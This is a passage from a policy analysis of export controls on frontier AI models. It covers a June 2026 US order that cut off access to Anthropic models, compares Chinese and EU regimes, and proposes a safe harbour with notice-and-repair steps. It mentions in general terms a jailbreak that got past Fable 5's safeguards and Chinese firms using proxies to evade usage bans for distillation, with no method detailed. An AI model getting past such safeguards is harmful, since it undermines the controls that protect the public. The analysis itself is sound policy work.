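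| Who checks | The exporter; BIS and a reviewer at Fort Meade for sensitive products | The exporter | A committee of US departments | Chip suppliers and data centres; BIS if they need a licence | Anthropic; BIS for any licence |
| Time before access | None for most products; up to 30 days for some, not counting pauses | None | Originally 30 days for the committee, not counting questions; then none | None if the rule does not apply; otherwise up to 90 days for a licence, not counting pauses | Up to 90 days for a licence, not counting pauses, with refusal likely |
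| Reports | Yearly product lists; sales twice a year for sensitive items | None | Shipment records; inspections | Reports for US companies' chips in five countries | None specified publicly |
| After an honest mistake | Civil fine possible for a wrong classification or a barred customer | Civil fine possible for a barred customer, but not for unforeseeable misuse | Civil fine possible for the wrong item or site | No violation of this control by a supplier that lacked knowledge | Civil fine possible for each foreign user, if use is an export |

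BIS can tighten each of the four regimes and can override ENC or ACE with an "is informed" letter. Until it does so, an exporter can decide whether to serve a customer by reading the conditions. The only criterion Anthropic could apply from the June order was the definition of a foreign person.

The comparison is a little unfair to Commerce in one respect, because BIS would find it harder to classify a general AI model once and leave it alone. An encryption product or a hacking tool has a fairly definite function that an engineer can describe on a form. A general AI model can write a contract, find a software flaw and explain chemistry, and a new jailbreak can expose abilities that the developer thought it had blocked. That is a reason to review models more often or to monitor their use, but it does not explain why a hospital employee's nationality should determine whether they can use a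 model.

### A German hospital's security team

Suppose a public hospital in Hamburg has a team of six people who protect its patient records and medical devices. Five are German and one is Iranian. They want to buy US security products and use a US AI model to look for flaws in the hospital's software.

The team first orders an encrypted remote-access system. If the system is an ordinary product, the American seller classifies it and ships it the same day under ENC. If it is a network penetration tool that BIS has not yet reviewed, the seller can ship it as soon as the seller files a classification request, because Germany is on the list of friendly countries. The seller would include the hospital's name and address in its next sales report. If the hospital bought the tool from a German reseller, the manufacturer might report only the reseller.

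Next, the team wants software that simulates a break-in. ACE lets the seller supply it immediately, without an application or a report. Germany is not in Country Group D, so the limits on government customers would not apply even if ACE treated a public hospital as a government customer. The seller must have no reason to think that the team will attack somebody else's network, but the team may test the hospital's own systems with its permission.

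ACE does not authorise the release of controlled technology or source code to Iranian citizens in Germany, so the seller may need a licence to share the tool's inner workings with the Iranian colleague. This restriction does not affect the other five, and the seller does not have to suspend the product for every hospital in Europe while it identifies Iranian users.

Validated end-user status would be of little use to the hospital. Exporters can already send it most products without a licence or under an exception, and the general programme was not designed for customers in Germany. If the hospital rented computing power from a validated data centre elsewhere, the operator might have to describe its customers to BIS, but the hospital would not need its own approval.

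Suppose the team rents 16 H100s in Frankfurt to run an open model on confidential records. The remote-computing rule does not restrict this, because the hospital has its headquarters in Germany and no Chinese parent. The Iranian employee's nationality does not affect this test. If a Chinese group bought the hospital, it would count as a Chinese customer under the headquarters test, but 16 chips provide only about 2 per cent of the threshold. The data centre would need to consider a licence only if it had to add the hospital's use to that of much larger Chinese customers.

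Finally, the team opens Fable 5 on the evening of June 12, 2026 and asks it to check some of the hospital's code. Anthropic has to refuse all six members. They cannot get access by proving where they work, showing that the hospital owns the code or promising not to attack anyone, because the order makes no exception for any of these.

Lutnick's second letter does not help the team, because the hospital is not one of the listed US institutions. The team gets Fable 5 back on July 1. Throughout the shutdown, an American company could have sold software built for breaking into computers to the same hospital without a licence or a waiting period.

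## How do China and the European Union license the export of AI models?

China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI models in October 2026, but its Commerce Ministry said foreigners could keep using most of them through apps and APIs. The European Union has no export control specifically for AI models. Neither has a general rule against foreign use of a hosted model, the kind of access Lutnick stopped on June 12, though officials in both places have broad powers to intervene.

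### A draft list and a duty already in force

Announcement No. 48, which China's Commerce Ministry (2026) issued with the science ministry on October 16, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also ordered exporters of those technologies to start registering their exports that day.

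The additions to the catalogue were a draft, open for comment until November 15, and the ministries set no date for a final version. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described them as proposed. Companies may get little warning of the final text. When the ministries revised the catalogue in 2025, the changes took effect the day they were published, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted* (2025).

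The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licenses the technology for use abroad;
- lets a foreign person or company become its owner or actual controller;
- does anything else for which the ministry has demanded registration, by notice or similar means.

The company uses a government website to enter the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. It must work out for itself whether its technology is on the list. Exports that had begun but not finished by October 16 also count.

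As written, the announcement creates a duty to report, with no waiting period and no grounds for rejecting a registration. But a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote on October 22 that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). That wording sounds like permission, so a developer who read the post would probably wait for some sign of approval before exporting.

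If the post is accurate, both companies registered within six days. Neither had commented, and the post did not mention how many other companies had registered or were still waiting.

### Three tests for a restricted model

Rong Zhihui (2026), in *Nowhere to Run, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for a Chinese news magazine, sets out the technical tests in the draft. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

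- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure BIS used in the AI Diffusion Rule;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the ten best in the world.

The parameter test can cover models that the first test misses. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters to process each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. That is less than a tenth of the first threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its parameter count.

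A developer can calculate before training whether its model will meet the first two tests, but not the third, because the model's rank depends on what competitors release. Rong does not specify a ranking, and different benchmarks would produce different lists. The third test has one advantage over a fixed threshold, because it stops covering a model as better ones appear.

The draft would also restrict the export of models trained on "important data", whatever their size, and prohibit the export of models trained on "core data". Chinese law defines core data as data that concerns national security, vital parts of the economy and similar interests. A small model trained on sensitive government records could therefore face a stricter rule than the largest commercial chatbot.

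Separate entries cover AI agents, computing clusters and hacking. One entry restricts planning technology for agents that can break a task into 20 or more steps with a stated accuracy. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson (2026) said the hacking entries would, for example, prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. US officials worried about similar abilities in Fable 5.

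### How to get a Chinese licence

China licenses the export of restricted technologies but not prohibited ones. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state-run Global Times, stressed that restricted technologies would remain exportable.

China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export set out the ordinary procedure, which has two stages. The exporter first applies to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to decide, with advice from the science authorities. If the commerce authorities approve the application, they issue a letter of intent. The exporter may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign customer and sign a contract only after receiving this letter. It then submits the contract, and the authorities have another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence.

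China's two reviews total about nine weeks, excluding public holidays and the negotiation between them, which is shorter than BIS's 90-day limit. But a Chinese company has to ask permission before it seriously negotiates, while a US company can agree a deal first and make it conditional on a licence.

The ministry promised automatic licences, and nearly immediate export, for several activities, including releasing AI technology as open source, building and running a company's own computing centres abroad, and conducting joint research that uses foreign resources. It also promised more help for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects.

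Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. If the servers belong to the developer's own overseas cloud, or the risk is otherwise "relatively controllable", the developer may qualify for an automatic licence. A developer installing the model in a foreign bank's data centre would probably have to go through both stages.

### Open weights

The draft does not cover technology that is already public. Rong applies this to four Chinese models:

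| Model | Position under the tests | Weights | Effect of the draft, according to Rong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Open version available | No real restriction on the open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Open version available | No real restriction on the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters, but in the world's top ten | Public | No real restriction |
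| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Closed | No exemption for public technology |

A new model is not public before its release, however, so the exemption seems to cover only weights that are already online, and the developer seems to need an automatic licence for the first publication. The reported registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax fit this reading. Even a quick approval gives Chinese officials a chance to object, which US officials lack because publishing weights in the United States requires no filing with BIS. It will remain unclear how automatic the Chinese licences are until a developer tries to publish a model that worries the government.

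### Hosted access to Chinese models

The main test, according to the ministry's spokesperson, is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a company offers a restricted model abroad through an API, an app, a website or subscription software, the ministry does not consider this an export of the model's technology. It takes the same view of lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, although the user then receives a working copy of that version.

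A Canadian lawyer could therefore send prompts to a restricted model in Hangzhou without proving their nationality or employer. The October clearance concerned the release and licensing of DeepSeek's underlying technology. It did not open the service to people outside China, who, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, were already using the company's models.

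This is a clearer answer than BIS has given about AI, but the spokesperson mentioned only restricted models, so it is uncertain whether a company may offer foreigners an API for a prohibited one. The main text of the announcement also does not mention hosted access, so Chinese developers are relying on an official explanation, much as American companies relied on BIS's cloud opinions before June 2026.

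### Manus and other refusals

China's entries were still in draft, so it could not yet have refused a licence under them. The best guide to how its government treats a sale it dislikes is the case of Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, Rong reports, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The government blocked the deal under its powers over foreign investment, so a licence under the technology catalogue might not have allowed it to proceed.

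The catalogue can also change in the middle of a transaction. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list with immediate effect. ByteDance then needed permission to transfer the algorithm that made TikTok valuable.

### The EU's list

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, works more like the US system than China's does. It has a common control list, Annex I, but national authorities issue the licences, so a developer in Paris applies to the French authority.

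Annex I, which the European Commission updated in September 2025, has no entry for model weights. It covers quantum computers, some advanced chips and "neural computers", but the last term means hardware built to imitate neurons, not a model running on ordinary chips. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a computing threshold for AI models of 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of models above that threshold have extra safety duties, but exceeding it does not mean they need an export licence.

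The nearest entries cover software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", and technology for developing it. A general model that can also write attack code is hard to describe as specially designed for that purpose. A model trained solely to break into networks would be much more likely to fall under these entries.

The EU regulation's definition of an export could fit hosted access better than the US definition does. It includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU, so a government might argue that offering a model through an API exports it, even though the customer receives only answers. This would make little practical difference for an ordinary model, because neither sending the weights nor offering the API normally needs a licence. But, as under US rules, an answer that contains controlled technology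 could itself be an export.

EU export licensing depends more on the user's location than on their citizenship. The EU has no general deemed-export rule, so a French laboratory can usually show controlled technology to a Canadian employee in Paris without a licence. The main exception is technical assistance to visitors who live abroad, if it is for certain weapons or military uses.

EU sanctions can restrict hosted AI directly. In October 2025 the EU barred its companies from providing certain AI services to recipients in Russia. The ban applies to the service, so it does not depend on whether prompting a hosted model counts as exporting it.

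### General authorisations

The EU offers eight general export authorisations for listed items. These resemble BIS's licence exceptions. The broadest, EU001, lets exporters send most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States.

An exporter that uses EU001 must notify its national authority within 30 days of the first export, or beforehand if the authority requires it. The authority may also make the exporter register first. Registration is automatic, and the authority has ten working days to acknowledge it. Each member state decides what the exporter must report afterwards.

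EU007 covers many transfers of software and technology within a corporate group to countries including Brazil, India, Israel and Singapore, provided the exporter has an internal compliance programme. EU008 covers some encryption products. If the EU ever listed model weights, it could cover them with similar authorisations, and a developer could then send weights to an approved country after a simple registration.

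The exporter bears the risk of misreading the conditions. A national authority can bar an exporter from using a general authorisation if it reasonably suspects that the exporter cannot comply. The exporter also cannot use the authorisation for a particular shipment if officials inform it that the goods may be for a forbidden weapons or military use.

Exports outside these authorisations need a national licence, and the regulation sets no common deadline for one. If a member state has refused a sale in the previous three years, any other member state must consult it before approving an essentially identical one. One refusal can therefore make a licence harder to get elsewhere in the EU. AI models are not on the list, so it is unsurprising that no refusal involving one is publicly known.

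### Thresholds, applications, hosting and discretion

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold for models | None since November 2026 | In draft: computation, parameters or world ranking, plus tests based on data | None for exports |
| Application route | BIS licence, up to 90 days not counting pauses | Registration now; under the draft, a two-stage or automatic licence | National licence with no common deadline; general authorisations for many listed items |
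| Hosted access | Treated as an export in the June 12 order; no general rule for AI | Outside the controls for restricted models, according to the ministry | Not specifically addressed; restricted for Russia through sanctions |
| Official discretion | Confidential letters with immediate effect | Registration by notice, an unclear ranking test and separate investment powers | Notices about forbidden uses; national controls on unlisted items |

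China's draft has the most detailed thresholds, but it would restrict exports of model weights more than the United States now does. For example, a Chinese developer whose closed model met one of the three tests would need a licence to send the weights to a company in India, while a US developer generally would not. The draft is more lenient on hosted access. Fable 5 would probably have counted as restricted under its top-ten test, but foreign customers could have kept using the model.

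European officials have a counterpart to the "is informed" letter. They can require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. These military uses mostly concern making or maintaining military equipment, so they don't easily cover a foreign intelligence officer's use of a chatbot.

A member state has a wider power to restrict or prohibit the export of unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights. France could try to use this power against a French developer's model. France would have to notify the Commission and the other member states of the measure and its reasons, and the Commission would publish the measure. The developer could also challenge the measure in the French courts, without facing the exemption from ordinary judicial review that ECRA gives US export controls.

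## Should there be a safe harbour for access to frontier models, and in what form?

A safe harbour for hosted access is probably worth creating, as long as the government can still stop a dangerous model within hours. A developer that had taken agreed precautions would get a written warning, time to fix a fault and the right to keep serving customers it had already checked. In June 2026 such a rule would probably have kept Mythos 5 available to its approved partners, though it might not have kept Fable 5 available to the general public.

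### The case for wide discretion

When a developer releases a model, nobody fully knows what it can do. Schneider contrasts this with fighter jets, whose range and speed officials know years before they decide who may buy one. A thousand testers can attack a model for months and still miss something that a million customers find in a week. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch, although testers had already spent thousands of hours on them.

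If someone finds a reliable way to shut down hospital computers, officials cannot wait for a hearing before suspending access to a model. A notice period would give anyone who had heard of the flaw time to use it. Wrongly suspending access is also a less serious error than wrongly allowing it, because a developer can resume sales but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

Published criteria would help adversaries too. Suppose Commerce promised not to restrict any model that refused 99 per cent of a published set of hacking requests. A foreign intelligence service would then concentrate on requests outside the set.

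Test results also go out of date. A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if someone finds a new jailbreak or connects it to a new tool. A safe harbour based on the old result would still protect the developer after officials had learned that the result no longer held.

Discretion also gave the government leverage. During the 18-day shutdown, Anthropic built a classifier against Amazon's technique and promised federal agencies earlier access to some future models. It might have done both anyway, but probably not as quickly.

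Several critics of the June order accept part of this case. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, wants predictable rules but told Schneider that draconian controls would be warranted against an actively hostile company. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, is inclined to believe the people who saw briefings on the threat. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

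These arguments justify acting first and explaining afterwards, but not issuing an order with no public reasons and no end date. Officials can describe the general danger within days without revealing how to exploit it.

### Distillation and the September advisory

A jailbreak may call for action within hours, but distillation goes on for months. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

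US developers bar many of these customers, so the companies allegedly evaded the bans by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of engineers. They also allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide users' details, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

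The agencies also report that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, though that passage doesn't give the quantity or the dates. Fable 5 was on public sale for three days before the June order and again after Commerce lifted the order on June 30. If Moonshot used the public service, the order delayed its collection by only about 18 days.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies place its distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these for later versions of its own models, in which case the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state. The error does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

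China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller reply from the Commerce Ministry, which described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not answer the more specific charge that the companies had used proxies to evade US developers' restrictions.

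It is also uncertain how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of how hard the companies tried, but it doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from American models' answers.

Even if the agencies are right, an order based on nationality is a poor defence. The June order stopped distillers from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic shut out everybody. If Anthropic had checked passports instead, a distiller could have paid Americans to open accounts. The agencies recommend measures that developers can take without knowing anyone's citizenship. They advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, subscriptions with implausibly heavy use, and similar patterns across several providers. They also suggest subtly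 altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

### What the order cost defenders and customers

Krikorian mainly complains that the government took a repair tool away from people who needed it. In a single release, Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, though the projects had patched only 97 of them.

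Those figures show how useful such models can be to defenders, but they do not measure what defenders lost in June, because they come from the April model, which the order did not name. With about 94 per cent of the disclosed flaws still unpatched, many projects also had enough known flaws to work on without finding more. Krikorian himself says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws. The loss was probably greater for teams that used the models to write and test repairs, or had built them into their daily work.

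The harm to customers is easier to document. Every business that used Fable 5, including those in allied countries such as Britain, lost access within hours. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion, the legal software company suing the government, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. This is a litigant's claim, but a small company that had built its product on one model would plausibly be in trouble after two weeks without it.

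It is much less clear whether foreign customers then switched to other countries' models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download and run the model. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three and write that none of this was coincidence.

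The timing and slogans may well have been responses to the order, but Z.ai cannot have trained a large model overnight. None of the three announcements shows that a customer left Anthropic, or that these models could do what Fable 5 did. A Japanese service that depends on US technology may still be within BIS's reach. Downloaded weights are safer for the buyer because neither the developer nor a government can easily disable them.

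Graylin and Rosenwasser's best evidence of a shift comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as price, because it began well before June. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to what banks and ministries do.

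The order gave foreign buyers a new reason for caution. The R Street Institute calls the order an effective advertisement for countries to develop their own AI. A ministry choosing a model to use for ten years must now consider that Washington might withdraw access overnight, even if the ministry has no current plans to switch.

US developers have a similar difficulty. McGuire thinks Anthropic's competitors must be wondering whether they will inevitably get a letter once someone finds a fault in a sufficiently powerful model. They can plan for a review of known length, but not for an order that could arrive at any time and last indefinitely.

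### How much time a cut-off buys

A cut-off denies attackers an ability only until they can get it elsewhere. Opinions differ on how long that takes. On Schneider's podcast in June 2026, McGuire made a rough guess that open models were a year behind and would match Mythos in about eight months. Two weeks later, Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that the leading Chinese models were already at or near the frontier.

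If McGuire's guess was right, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos by about February 2027. If Commerce had kept the June order in force until then, it would have gained a useful delay of eight months. The order lasted 18 days, less than a tenth of that.

The real delay could be shorter. An attacker has to get past a hosted model's filters and may lose the account, but can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and run it in private. A slightly weaker open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a hosted one. Attackers can also turn immediately to other closed models. Krikorian notes that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten.

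If distillation explains most of China's progress, cutting off foreign access could also lengthen the American lead. But a short-lived order against one developer would do little, because distillers take data from several US companies at once.

Defenders can use these months to repair software before everyone has the new abilities. Project Glasswing was created for this purpose, which requires hospitals, banks and software projects to keep their access while the public waits. The June order cut off the partners as well, which used up 14 days of the lead for those on Lutnick's later list and at least 18 for others.

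### What reformers want

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, proposes a statutory review agency built on CAISI, with stricter remedies for greater dangers. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could demand narrower access and better logs. It could temporarily restrict a highly dangerous model whose safeguards users can bypass, and issue an emergency order against an acute threat to national security.

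Every new frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release. If somebody later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to examine the claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough to check one alleged exploit, because the agency would already have the results of the earlier review.

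This would protect developers from an excessive response and customers from an indefinite one. It would also create the mandatory check before release that President Trump disclaimed in his June executive order. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year.

According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models, in a June essay. Such tests protect the public more directly than they protect the developer, because a company that passes could still receive an export order later. They also create a risk of favouritism if the administration chooses the tester. Rasser's remedies include fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing outside evaluators and the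 same procedure for every developer.

The Center for American Progress focuses on the limits of presidential power. It would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, though it doesn't specify the number of days, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Its most useful idea is that these protections should apply whichever legal authority the government relies on, so that officials could not avoid them by citing a different statute.

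R Street goes further and rejects export controls on hosted models, arguing that they need physical chokepoints. Providers cannot easily check a user's nationality, which supports the argument. It is less persuasive about shutting off a model entirely, because the provider's servers are a chokepoint. In June, Anthropic cut off access worldwide in less than five hours. If Commerce gave up export controls altogether, it would lose one way of blocking a known foreign military customer.

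#### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced on July 23, 2026 would give the government explicit power to stop a model. The more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. By September, it had not moved past its first referral to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first give the developer notice and a chance to repair the fault, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. Each order would have to explain what the developer must do and when the Secretary would lift the restriction.

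The test for an imminent catastrophic risk is looser than it sounds, because the Secretary could act on a serious risk that exists now without finding that an attack is close. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. It defines an imminent one as "present or impending".

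If this bill had been law in June, Lutnick could still have stopped both models on the first evening. A provisional order could have lasted until July 27, almost four weeks longer than the real one. Anthropic could have requested a hearing, but Commerce would have had 30 days to decide the case, and no court could have reviewed the provisional order in the meantime except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's best option would have been to apply to have the order removed, since the Secretary would have had to decide that application within 14 days.

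Anthropic would have gained information and leverage more than speed. Lutnick would have had to state criteria for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. At the hearing, Commerce would have had to show Anthropic the information it had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. In June, four members of Congress, including Obernolte and another sponsor, Scott Franklin, asked Lutnick for many of these details and got no public answer.

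Section 8 would also be the only lawful way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any other action taken on that ground. But Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could do the same and argue that section 8 does not apply. A court might reject that argument, since the bill covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but Congress could remove the doubt by mentioning export controls in the bill.

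The bill requires the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. It gives the assessors broad immunity from lawsuits if a catastrophe follows, but gives the developers none. A favourable assessment does not prevent an emergency order either, so the bill contains no safe harbour for access.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The second bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Lieu, who now chairs the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill this session, according to Broadband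 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

Anthropic could already shut its models down, as it proved in June, but it had no way to block some users while keeping others. The ability to slow or limit a model would help with that, but the ability only to shut it down would not. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified.

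If Congress passed both bills, it would also have to coordinate them. The FRONTIER Act would override other powers to stop a model on the same ground as the Act, unless those powers expressly refer to the Act. Without coordination, Homeland Security and Commerce might disagree during an emergency about who was in charge.

### A safe harbour in practice

These proposals contain most of what a workable safe harbour needs. The version below is an illustration, and its deadlines are open to argument. A developer could choose whether to join. It would qualify if it:

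- gave CAISI the model 30 days before release, together with an outside evaluator's report;
- screened business customers for location and ownership, using checks that BIS had published;
- monitored accounts for the signs of distillation in the September advisory;
- reported any serious bypass of its safeguards to the government within 24 hours;
- kept a register of verified organisations that it could serve separately from the public.

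Verification would apply to the organisation and cover its employees whatever their nationality. BIS would publish the criteria and give reasons for any refusal. A German hospital or a Californian software company could register before any problem arose, much as a buyer of hacking tools can qualify under BIS's existing exceptions.

To qualify for the safe harbour, a developer would have to detect, report and repair faults, but would not need a model that nobody can jailbreak. Reddie argues that a regime that assumes perfect technical control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models at all.

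In return, it would owe no fine if a forbidden user deceived it despite the required checks. The government could restrict its hosted service only by following these steps:

| Step | Time limit | Who keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of the fault, with secret details going to cleared staff | 72 hours to repair it | Everyone |
| Restriction, if the repair fails | Lapses after 7 days unless an independent evaluator confirms the danger; 30 days at most | Verified organisations and the developer's staff |
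| Emergency override, without notice | Takes effect at once, with the same limits | The same, unless a written finding covers them too |
| Renewal | New evidence and a published decision | As the decision specifies |

A court could review any restriction after the seven days. The government would have to prove its case and could not reissue a lapsed order on the same facts.

This design only partly answers the objection about published criteria. The government would publish the procedure and the customer checks but could keep its tests of hacking ability secret, so a developer would not know in advance whether a new fault would count as dangerous. The developer would still know how long it had to fix one and which customers it could keep serving.

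BIS could adopt most of this by regulation, but it could also withdraw the regulation without consulting anyone. A developer would get much firmer protection from a statute that covered export controls, emergency economic powers and any other authority, as the Center for American Progress suggests.

### June 2026 under these rules

Anthropic might not have qualified for the safe harbour. It had let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards, and it already excluded Chinese-owned companies. But it is not known to have handed over the model 30 days before launch, and according to public accounts, Amazon told officials about the bypass. If Anthropic had known of the bypass for more than 24 hours without reporting it, it would have lost its protection.

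If it did qualify, and the call at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12 was a formal notice, Anthropic would have had until 1 p.m. on Monday to repair the fault. CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate, so Commerce could have restricted public access to Fable 5 from June 15.

The independent evaluator would have reported by June 22. On the published evidence, it would probably have found a narrow fault, since weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The restriction would then have lapsed after a week. If the evaluator had found that the bypass exposed something more serious, the public could have lost access to Fable 5 until July 15, two weeks longer than it did.

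| | What happened | Notice and repair | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public users of Fable 5 | Lost it from June 12 to June 30 | Lose it from June 15 to June 22, or to July 15 if the evaluator confirms the danger | Lose it from June 12 to June 19, or to July 12 if the evaluator confirms the danger |
| Verified businesses using Fable 5 | Lost it from June 12 to June 30 | Keep it | Keep it, unless a finding covers them |
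| Mythos 5 partners | Lost it for at least two weeks | Keep it | Keep it, unless a finding covers them |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from both models at first | Keep access | Keep access, unless a finding covers them |

The biggest change would have been for Mythos 5. The bypass concerned Fable 5's filters, so officials would have needed separate evidence against Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use. If they distrusted the South Korean telecommunications firm, they could have suspended that firm alone. A defender in Hamburg could also have kept working if the hospital had registered.

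Lutnick would probably have used the override, because an official who tells a company that the goal is to take its models offline is unlikely to choose a 72-hour warning. He would then have had to put his reasons in writing that evening and persuade an evaluator within a week. Officials may have had secret evidence strong enough to persuade the evaluator, in which case the public shutdown would have been justified and the safe harbour should not have prevented it.

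### How it could fail

The override is the weakest part. If Secretaries declare every fault an emergency, the notice period will have no effect. The seven-day limit and the ban on reissuing the same order make abuse harder, but judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and a determined official can usually find a new fact to justify another order.

The evaluator might also be too weak. CAISI is part of Commerce, and Krikorian reports that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order. An evaluator that depended on Commerce for its budget would struggle to contradict the Secretary. Outside firms might also hesitate to contradict their clients if they depended on developers for their fees. Either kind of evaluator could be overwhelmed if three companies released powerful models in the same month.

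Officials might favour large American companies when adding verified organisations to the register, approving them quickly while a Kenyan hospital waits for months. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help, but a small charity would still find the forms harder than a bank would. Small developers would also be at a disadvantage, because a month's delay and an outside report cost them more relative to their size.

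Attackers would try to gain access through verified organisations, either by stealing an employee's account or by setting up a respectable-looking company. The agencies' description of transfer stations suggests that some distillers already have the money and patience for this. Developers would still have to monitor verified accounts, and the government would still need the power to suspend any of them immediately.

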